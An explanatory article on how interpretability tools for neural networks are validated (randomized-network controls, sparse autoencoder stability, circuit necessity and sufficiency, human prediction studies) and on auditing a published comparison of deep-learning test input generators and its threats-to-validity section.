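A failing scenario shows that a network makes a mistake but not why. To find out why, developers can inspect the network's internals, for example to check whether a driving network steers by the lane markings or by the shadows next to them. The tools for such inspections also need validation.

Four kinds of tool are common:

- An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it influences the network's answer.
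- A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the outputs of one layer. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about that property.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's outputs as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.
- Circuit analysis looks for a small group of components that together produce a particular behavior.

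### Running the analysis on random weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should make an explanation of what it learned disappear. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this test for attribution maps. The researchers randomized all the weights at once, all of them in stages, or only those in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it probably doesn't depend on what the network learned. An edge detector's output, for example, stays the same because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network's weights.

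The test also works for other tools if the explanation comes with a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The evaluator runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on several randomized control networks, then calculates

p-value = (1 + randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + all randomized networks)

If 3 of 100 randomized networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but only if none scores as high as the trained network.

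This version of the test comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper revised in November 2026. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of comparisons.

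The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and summarized each layer's outputs as a set of components. Some components correlated with whether the sentence was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, so they are an easy case. Effects that are much larger than chance but no larger than those in a randomized network are harder cases.

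The paper tests for such effects with three probing tasks and 100 randomized networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Result compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better, although all are much better than guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
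| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are significantly better |

Even a randomized BERT gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to accompany praise. For the third task, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. A probe on the output of the randomized layers explained about 38%, and one on the output of the trained layers explained slightly more than that. When the embeddings are kept, the comparison tests whether the later layers add anything, not whether the network learned anything about places, so an evaluator has to report which weights were randomized.

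### Four ways an explanation can fail

*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four failure modes. The examples here are invented.

| Failure mode | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another seed or another sample of sentences gives a different explanation | Repeated runs, measures of uncertainty and corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | A researcher allows only linear explanations, and even the best one fits poorly | Reporting how much the best explanation gets wrong |
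| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits reproduce the behavior equally well | Further interventions, or reporting every explanation that fits |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe finds sentiment in a layer, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it there | Randomized control networks, or a narrower claim |

The random BERT example combines the first and last problems. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better statistics can't solve it, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network still gives the right answer with either neuron switched off, so a circuit consisting only of A explains the behavior perfectly, and so does a circuit consisting only of B. More data doesn't help choose between them, and neither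 does preferring the simplest explanation, since both circuits have one neuron.

Interventions can distinguish between the candidate explanations. If someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 similarly refutes the explanation that only A matters, so only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

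The paper argues that even researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm, and who aim to find it, need evidence that singles out that algorithm. It therefore asks researchers to state which behavior and inputs they are explaining, how much the explanation gets wrong, how uncertain it is, and which alternatives fit equally well. It also asks them to compare the result with a suitable control. It exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

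### Objections to randomized controls

A random network can carry real structure from its inputs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. A separate language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which marked tokens in new texts activated the feature.

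They scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. In a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, the scores were close to chance.

The noise control helps explain the overlap. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces a consistent pattern even in a random network. An autoencoder can therefore devote a feature to the word, and a language model can describe that feature correctly even though training didn't create it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of text. They also point to an earlier study of chess, where useful concepts aren't necessarily rare and autoencoders extracted much more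 meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

A different measure distinguished the trained language models from the randomized ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomized models they still responded to only one or a few. High description scores are therefore poor evidence of learned computation, but this doesn't mean the autoencoders found nothing in the trained models.

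Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained and a random network may both rightly highlight it. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative signals when tracing an answer back to the pixels, had failed the original test. Yona and Greenfeld tried it on tasks where the trained and random networks' maps should differ. In one task, the network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

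The test can also reward useless maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. But a faithful map should stay partly the same when someone randomizes only the upper layers. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do.

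Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images to check whether the regions that a map marked as important affected the prediction. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient method on this test, though it had done worse under randomization. Randomization alone is therefore a poor basis for ranking attribution methods. It is more useful for checking a particular claim, for example that a probe's accuracy reflects something the network learned.

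### Random parts and new seeds in sparse autoencoders

An evaluator can also randomize the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, while the rest learned from a trained language model. These versions scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 versus 0.90), on finding known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 versus 0.72).

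The version that came closest to the original on reconstruction and description was only partly random. Training could adjust each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature at this limit has turned by about 37° and can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start, so there was considerable room for learning.

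To test whether autoencoders find the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial layer outputs from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the outputs. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

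Another check is to retrain the autoencoder with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

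reappearance rate = (other autoencoders that contain a similar feature) / (all other autoencoders)

A feature with matches in 76 of the other 95 autoencoders has a rate of 0.80. The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and either difference could explain the gap between 30% and 75%.

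Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, such as word fragments, in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the layer's possible outputs with every seed, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two maps can describe the same plane with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. A researcher might therefore be able to defend a claim about the region even when no single feature in it reappears.

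In their review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability along with reconstruction quality. They define stability as the average similarity between the feature sets from every pair of seeds. If three seeds give pairwise similarities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, stability is 0.30. They also warn that few comparisons of autoencoder types account for variation between seeds, so a small advantage for one type may come from the seed. Circuits can be unstable too, and *Dead Salmons* cites research in which minor experimental choices changed the circuit a method found.

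### Necessity and sufficiency

Finding the same circuit with every seed doesn't show that the network relies on it. Barez and colleagues give formulas for testing that reliance by intervention. The evaluator switches off a component by replacing its output with a reference value, such as its average output.

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit switched off / original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else switched off) / (original performance)

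Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. With the circuit switched off, it answers 36% correctly, and with only the circuit left on, it answers 72%. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.36/0.90 = 0.6, and its sufficiency is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. For a baseline, the evaluator repeats both tests with random groups of components, each group the same size as the circuit. If switching off such a group lowers accuracy to 81%, the group's necessity is 0.1, and the circuit clearly matters more than an arbitrary group.

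A third score, specificity, measures whether the intervention mainly affects the target behavior:

specificity = (effect on the target behavior) / (sum of the effects on the target and control behaviors)

Switching off the circuit lowered accuracy by 54 points. If it also lowers accuracy on two unrelated tasks by 6 and 12 points, specificity is 54/(54 + 6 + 12) = 0.75.

The tiny network with two copying neurons shows why one score is not enough. Its accuracy is 100%, and X is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

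| Circuit | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 |

A tester who measured only necessity would conclude that neither neuron matters on its own, while one who measured only sufficiency would accept any of the three circuits. The necessity score of 0.5 is also misleading, because with both neurons switched off the output is always 0, which is still right half the time. Measuring performance as accuracy above chance raises the score to 1.

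According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behavior. One reason is that backup pathways can compensate when a component is removed, so a small effect from removing it doesn't prove that the component is normally unused.

### Four tests of a "valence" direction

Researchers have found directions in language models that they describe with terms such as emotion or pain. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested one such interpretation, that a direction measures valence, or how good or bad something is for whoever experiences it. A direction that measured valence might bear on whether a model's welfare deserves consideration.

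Four language models moved through text mazes in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the episodes, the model found out three steps in advance where the wind would take it. The researchers averaged the internal outputs separately for good and bad outcomes and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A model's position along this direction is a single number, which should be higher after good outcomes.

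They expressed how well the reading carries over to a new condition as

retained signal = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, the main model, a direction fitted to outcomes reported as numbers had an AUROC of 0.670. Its AUROC was 0.648 when the outcomes were reported in sentences instead, so 87% of the signal above chance remained. The next table summarizes the results before any further training, and the causal results are for Qwen3-4B.

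| Evidence | Expected if the reading measures the outcome's valence | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Numbers and sentences give the same reading | At least 87% of the signal remained in all four models | Yes |
| Discriminant | Knowing the outcome in advance makes no difference afterwards | Only 24% to 55% of the signal remained | No |
| Nomological (relations that theory predicts) | The gap between good and bad grows as the event approaches, and the reading helps predict future points | The gap grew in three of four models, but the reading added little about future points in any | Partly |
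| Causal: steering | Shifting the model along the direction changes its moves | 3.8% of moves changed, compared with at most 1% for random directions | Yes |
| Causal: removal | Removing the direction weakens the effect of the announcement | The difference in moves after good and bad announcements hardly changed (0.313 before, 0.303 after) | No |

The convergent result is weaker than it looks from the 87% figure. In Gemma-3-4B, AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.626, a retained signal of 161%. That percentage is high mostly because there was little signal to begin with. In the opposite direction, from sentences to numbers, Gemma retained only 37% and Qwen3-4B 69%.

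The discriminant failure is more informative. The researchers replayed Qwen3-4B's episodes and swapped the announcements of good and bad outcomes, which reversed the average reading after the event. Replacing the report of where the model had landed changed it little. The reading therefore depends on what the model had been told to expect, even after it knows the outcome, and does not measure only how good the outcome was. This would not count as a failure under some theories of emotion, in which valence depends on expectations.

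Steering and removal gave different answers because steering tests whether a direction can influence the model's moves, while removal tests whether the model normally relies on it. A bad announcement changed about 41% of moves and a good one 24%, so the direction accounts for little of the announcement's effect. But Li and colleagues removed the direction in only one or three layers and only at the current token, so the model might have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

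They then trained Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning. After training, the reading predicted future points much better, and removing the direction in three layers weakened the announcement's effect by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction still failed the discriminant test, with 40% of the signal retained. These changes come from one training run, so another seed might give different ones.

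### Can people predict the network from the explanation?

An explanation can be accurate but useless to the people who read it. Barez and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much it improves their predictions:

explanation utility = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share of correct predictions without it)

In a common version of this test, participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that chance performance differs from the 50% expected with two choices. They replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit.

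| Network | Accuracy in an earlier study | Accuracy with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% (62 participants) | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% (46 participants) | 26 points |

Participants could still work by elimination. If the least activating images show corn and one of the new images does too, the other new image is the better guess. ResNet-50 has the higher accuracy, but ViT-B/32 has the larger gain over its baseline. This reversal is uncertain because the gains differ by only about 3 points, and the two baselines alone give that difference a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if every answer is independent.

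Colin and colleagues then used a task in which participants could not answer by ruling out a second image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heat maps of where it responds and a synthetic image that activates it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants across this task and another in which people described features in words.

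The features came from six vision networks. ViT-B, trained on labeled images, had the highest typical score at 86. Four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, although it had the lowest score on the clicking task, so an explanation's persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether it helps. The chance level is calculated from the heat map, and people who just click on the most prominent object may exceed it. Testing a group that sees no explanation would measure this effect directly.

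*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether 174 participants could predict which of two images would activate a unit more, in three networks. Some participants first saw synthetic images made by an older method, others saw images made by one of two versions of a newer method, MACO, and the rest saw no synthetic images. Both MACO groups were significantly more likely to choose correctly than the group that saw the older method's images.

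Studies with human participants can cover only a small share of a network's features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named the concept behind a feature from five images and then predicted how strongly it would respond to 16 parts of each of ten more images. Two features took 25 minutes on average. Both were among the most strongly activated, and they responded to leafless branches and bodies of water, which are easy to name. Results for two such features are weak evidence about the thousands of others in the same autoencoder. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, testing more features stabilized a network's overall score more than collecting more answers per feature did, just as adding test images usually helps more than adding answers per image.

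## Auditing a published evaluation

Most readers learn about a testing tool from a paper and have no time to rerun its experiments. They can still judge how far the evidence supports the paper's claim by asking six questions in order.

| Question | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| What do the researchers claim? | A statement that names the tools, the kind of network and the kind of failure, and goes no further than the experiment |
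| What did they measure? | For each idea in the claim, such as "faults" or "diversity", a measure with independent evidence that it tracks that idea, and equal time or equal attempts for every tool |
| Who checked the inputs? | People who didn't know which tool made an image and who judged a random sample of each tool's failures, with separate counts for valid images and preserved labels |
| What did they repeat? | Whatever the claim generalizes over: the search if the claim concerns one network, the training if it concerns a kind of network |
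| Which subjects did they use? | Some pairs that differ only in the dataset and some that differ only in the architecture, with results for each |
| What did they share? | Enough for someone else to recalculate the results and look at the generated images |

A weak answer narrows what a paper can conclude, but seldom makes the paper worthless. If nobody checked the inputs, a reader can still learn how often the network's output changed, but not how often it was wrong.

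*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) answers part of the third question well. Before people judged the images, the researchers removed all information about their origin, including the generator's settings and the classifier's outputs.

### Four generators on three networks

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, published in April 2025, is useful to audit because it describes its procedure in detail. It compares four tools. DeepHunter alters images repeatedly and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep. DeepFault looks for neurons linked to wrong answers and changes images to activate them. AdvGAN trains a generative network to make small changes that cause errors, and Sinvad searches an autoencoder's compressed codes.

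For each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly, split them into ten groups of 100 and ran every tool on every group. The first number in each cell is the defect detection rate, the share of starting images from which the tool made at least one misclassified image. The second is the attack success rate, the share of all generated images that the network misclassified.

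| Tool | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ImageNet, EfficientNetB3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 38.2% | 72.0% / 6.0% | 34.0% / 2.3% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 1.0% | 90.0% / 90.0% | 42.6% / 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 99.1% | 83.8% / 83.8% | 32.0% / 32.0% |
| Sinvad | 89.0% / 89.0% | 52.3% / 80.2% | 100% / 100% |

The paper's main claim is that the tools' performance varies significantly with dataset complexity, and that tools that do well on simple datasets may do poorly on complex ones. The paper also offers the results as guidance for choosing a tool.

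The study does several things well. All four tools worked on the same starting images, and the researchers looked at similarity, variety and running time as well as failures. They list the changes they made to adapt the tools to ImageNet, and they report that Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet came from invalid images, some of them black.

### What the measures can support

The two failure rates measure how often a network's answer changes. A change on an invalid image counts the same as a real failure, which is how black images scored 100%.

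The detection rate also favors tools that make many attempts. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter had a success rate of 6.0% and a detection rate of 72.0%, so it must have made at least 12 images per starting image. For AdvGAN and DeepFault, each tool's two rates are always identical, which suggests one image per starting image. According to Guo and colleagues, generators are most often evaluated by counting the error-revealing inputs they find with a given amount of resources. A common time limit would have made the detection rates easier to compare.

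Sinvad's detection rate on CIFAR-10 is, oddly, the lower of its two rates. The researchers interpret this as a focus on adversarial examples over defect detection. A simpler explanation is that Sinvad produced an image for only about 65 of every 100 starting images. That would account for both rates, since 80.2% of 65 is about 52.

The researchers measured naturalness with LPIPS, the perceptual distance between an altered image and its original. They apparently averaged it over all generated images, including those that caused no failure, so the averages don't show how natural the failures look, which is what a tester needs to know. DeepHunter has the best value on ImageNet (0.22), but the network classified almost 98% of these images correctly. Similarly, DeepFault has a good value on MNIST (0.17), but 99% of its images caused no failure.

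The researchers also report that tools that cause more failures make less natural images. The rank correlation between detection rate and LPIPS is consistent with this on ImageNet (0.8) and CIFAR-10 (0.4), but not on MNIST (−0.4), where AdvGAN caused the most failures and had the best LPIPS value. With only four tools, even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in 24.

The evaluation measures diversity as the standard deviation of the perturbation magnitude, which is how much the pixels change. Suppose one tool only brightens images, but by varying amounts, while another adds fog, blur or rotation, always with the same total change. The first tool would get the higher diversity score, although the second makes more varied tests. For Sinvad on ImageNet, the average magnitude is infinite, which is impossible for images with ordinary pixel values and points to an error in the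 calculation or the images.

The researchers first list four measures, and they also report a fifth, running time. DeepFault was the fastest tool on MNIST, at 0.178 seconds per image, but it succeeded with only 1% of the images. It therefore needed about 18 seconds for each starting image that led to a failure, compared with about 3 seconds for DeepHunter and about 16 for AdvGAN.

The researchers timed each tool on only ten images, which inflates the time per image for tools with a long preparation phase. They attribute most of Sinvad's 57.6 seconds per image on MNIST to training its autoencoder. If training took all of that time, spreading it over 1,000 images would reduce the average to about 0.6 seconds.

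### Inputs, repeats and subjects

No person judged the images. The researchers acknowledge that LPIPS is only a proxy for naturalness and that other measures might contradict it. Human evaluation was probably feasible here, although they note that it isn't always. Having two assessors judge up to 100 failures for each of the 12 combinations would take at most 2,400 answers, and Riccio and Tonella collected about 2,160 for their comparison. Maryam and colleagues also measured validity and label preservation in a study they presented at a conference in the same month.

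Human judgments could change the results considerably. In Riccio and Tonella's study, 56 of Sinvad's 100 failures on MNIST were valid and kept their label. If the same share applied here, counting only such failures would lower Sinvad's detection rate from 89% to about 50%.

The ten repetitions are the ten groups of images, all tested on the same trained network. They show how much the results depend on the starting images, but a retrained LeNet-5 might have different weaknesses. The researchers also ran significance tests and calculated Vargha-Delaney effect sizes, which is good practice. But they call the effects large and report only that they are "above 0.5", which is true of any advantage, however small. Still, most of the gaps in the table are too wide to be due to the choice of images.

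Some of the figures are averages of DeepHunter's results over six coverage criteria, or of DeepFault's over three ways of identifying suspicious neurons. A tester would choose one version of a tool, and the versions may differ widely. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tested a modified DeepHunter on four image datasets. A run guided by k-multisection coverage took more than 52 hours on average, while one guided by neuron coverage took about 19.

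Default settings can matter even more. Vekariya and colleagues also varied the rule that decides which image to alter next. The share of starting images that led to a failure, essentially the detection rate, averaged 7% with the rule from the tool TensorFuzz, 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with a new rule that spreads attempts more evenly. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a default setting that a tester could easily change.

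The biggest problem for the main claim is the choice of subjects. Each dataset has its own network, so the effect of the dataset can't be separated from that of the architecture. DeepFault's detection rate was 1% on MNIST with LeNet-5 and 90% on CIFAR-10 with the much deeper VGG16. Training each network on the other's dataset as well would have fixed this with little extra work. Both architectures would probably also count as outdated under the ten hazards of Ghamizi and colleagues.

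The researchers also modified three of the tools for ImageNet, but failed to adapt Sinvad's autoencoder to the larger images. Sinvad's ImageNet result is therefore evidence about this adaptation, not about its search method in general.

Some of the conclusions don't match the numbers. The researchers write that performance tends to decline as datasets become more complex, but only AdvGAN's detection rate fell at each step. They call DeepFault consistent, although its detection rate ranged from 1% to 90%. Mzoughi's 2025 master's thesis, *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks*, includes the same study and repeats this description.

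### The main claim at the right strength

The evidence supports a narrower claim:

Four generators differed widely in how often they changed the answers of three trained networks, each with its own dataset, and their ranking changed from one network to the next. Nobody has checked how many of the changed answers were real failures.

This is still useful to a tester. Without Sinvad, whose ImageNet score came from invalid images, the order by detection rate on MNIST is AdvGAN, DeepHunter and DeepFault. The order is reversed on ImageNet, although AdvGAN and DeepHunter are only two percentage points apart there. A tester who chose a tool for photographs by its results on digits could therefore easily choose badly. But the study doesn't explain why the order changed, and it can't show which tool finds the most faults.

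### How well "threats to validity" sections work

Many papers have a section on what might be wrong with their results. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, this section covers internal, external and conclusion validity. It has no heading for construct validity, although several of the study's main problems concern what the measures mean. It discusses the choice of datasets and architectures under conclusion validity, but this belongs under external validity.

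Such gaps and mix-ups are common. Sjøberg and Bergersen analyzed 83 articles that had a passage on construct validity. Of these, 33 (40%) named no actual threat to it, and 51 covered internal validity in that passage. All three articles that defined construct validity as how well a set of indicators represents a concept kept to that definition, but 14 of the 15 that defined it as the relationship between theory and observation didn't keep to theirs.

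These figures depend partly on the definition of construct validity. Sjøberg and Bergersen use a narrow one. For example, they count participants' guesses about a study's purpose as a threat to internal validity, whereas Cook and Campbell listed this under construct validity in 1979. Sjøberg and Bergersen also classified the passages together instead of independently.

In *Reimagining Studies' Replication*, Azevedo, Vasconcelos and colleagues reviewed a different set of 83 papers, which were software engineering replications from 2022 to 2024, and the 126 original studies behind them. They conclude that replications report threats to validity more often than original studies do. But they excluded 41 replications that had no clearly marked threats section and did not apply this rule to the originals. The last column adds those 41 papers back, assuming that none of them named any threats.

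| Type of validity | Replications | Original studies | Replications, with the 41 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 76.2% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| Internal | 69.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Construct | 46.4% | 40.5% | 31.2% |
| Conclusion | 28.6% | 19.8% | 19.2% |

Replications no longer discuss any of the four types of validity more often than original studies do. Some of the excluded papers may have mentioned threats elsewhere, so the true figures for replications probably lie between the two columns. The review's text gives 51.0% for construct validity in original studies, but 51 is the number of original studies that discuss it, and the correct percentage is 40.5%. Under either calculation, researchers discuss construct and conclusion validity least.

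Prizewinning papers do little better at discussing threats to validity. In *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024) examined 91 papers that had won awards at a leading conference between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 20 discussed threats in depth, 51 did so superficially and 20 not at all. Two papers discussed how reducing one threat might increase another. Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues (2023) had already criticized threats-to-validity sections as laundry lists with little connection to the study.

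Researchers also have a reason to keep these sections vague, since a reviewer may reject a paper over a problem it admits. Lago and colleagues therefore ask reviewers not to penalize honest admissions. A reader should treat the section as a list of problems the researchers were willing to mention, and still ask the six questions.

### Which kind of validity should come first?

Reviewers disagree about what makes a study good. Mailach and colleagues repeated a survey from ten years earlier and compared the answers of 68 reviewers and editors with those of the original 79. Most respondents who had a preference still favored external over internal validity. Slightly more respondents than before wanted a balance between the two, but none of the changes in these preferences was statistically significant.

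Respondents who put external validity first mostly argued that it would make findings more useful in practice, and that tightly controlled experiments can be too artificial. Those who favored internal validity replied that without control, nobody can tell what caused a result. Others recommended a series of studies that starts with a controlled experiment and gradually widens. Most respondents wouldn't reject a paper merely for prioritizing the other kind of validity, but a few probably would.

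Control and external validity conflict less in evaluations of testing tools than in studies of programmers, because an evaluator can run the same tools with the same time limit on ten networks instead of one without losing control over the experiment. The main drawback is the extra computing time. A misclassified image is not a direct measurement of a fault. One respondent's reason for preferring external validity in studies without human participants, that these studies measure their results directly, therefore doesn't apply to test generators.

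An audit should check construct validity first, although the survey didn't offer it as a choice. One respondent complained that "NO ONE seems to know what construct validity means". Internal validity comes next, before external validity, because testing on more networks doesn't make an unfair comparison fair.

### What to publish

Most respondents also wanted more replications, but few regularly reviewed any. Some said that reviewers reject replications for lack of novelty, and others considered a replication valuable only if it contradicts the original. With the right files, other researchers can check much of a study without replicating it.

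| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Results of every run, for each tool, setting and subject | Recalculate averages and tests, and compare individual settings |
| Every assessor's answer, with codes instead of names | Calculate agreement and try other ways of handling disputed images |
| Generated inputs, with their starting images and expected labels | Check validity and labels, and apply new measures |
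| Seeds, software versions and hardware | Repeat a run and find out why a result differs |
| Trained weights | Test the same network, since retraining produces a different one |

The generated inputs released with an evaluation should include those that caused no failure, because without them nobody can recalculate a success rate. For the April 2025 study, the inputs would also let someone else carry out the missing human evaluation without rerunning the tools. Storage is rarely a good reason to leave them out. DeepHunter's ImageNet runs produced at least about 90,000 images over all six criteria, which would take up some 24 GB uncompressed. If that is too much, a random sample from each run is enough to estimate how many images are valid.

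Where a replication package is stored matters too. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* provides a package with detailed results, but it is in a folder on MEGA, a commercial file-sharing service, where the owner can change or delete it. A research archive such as Zenodo, which Azevedo and colleagues used, gives each version a permanent identifier, so readers can check the same files that the researchers analyzed.
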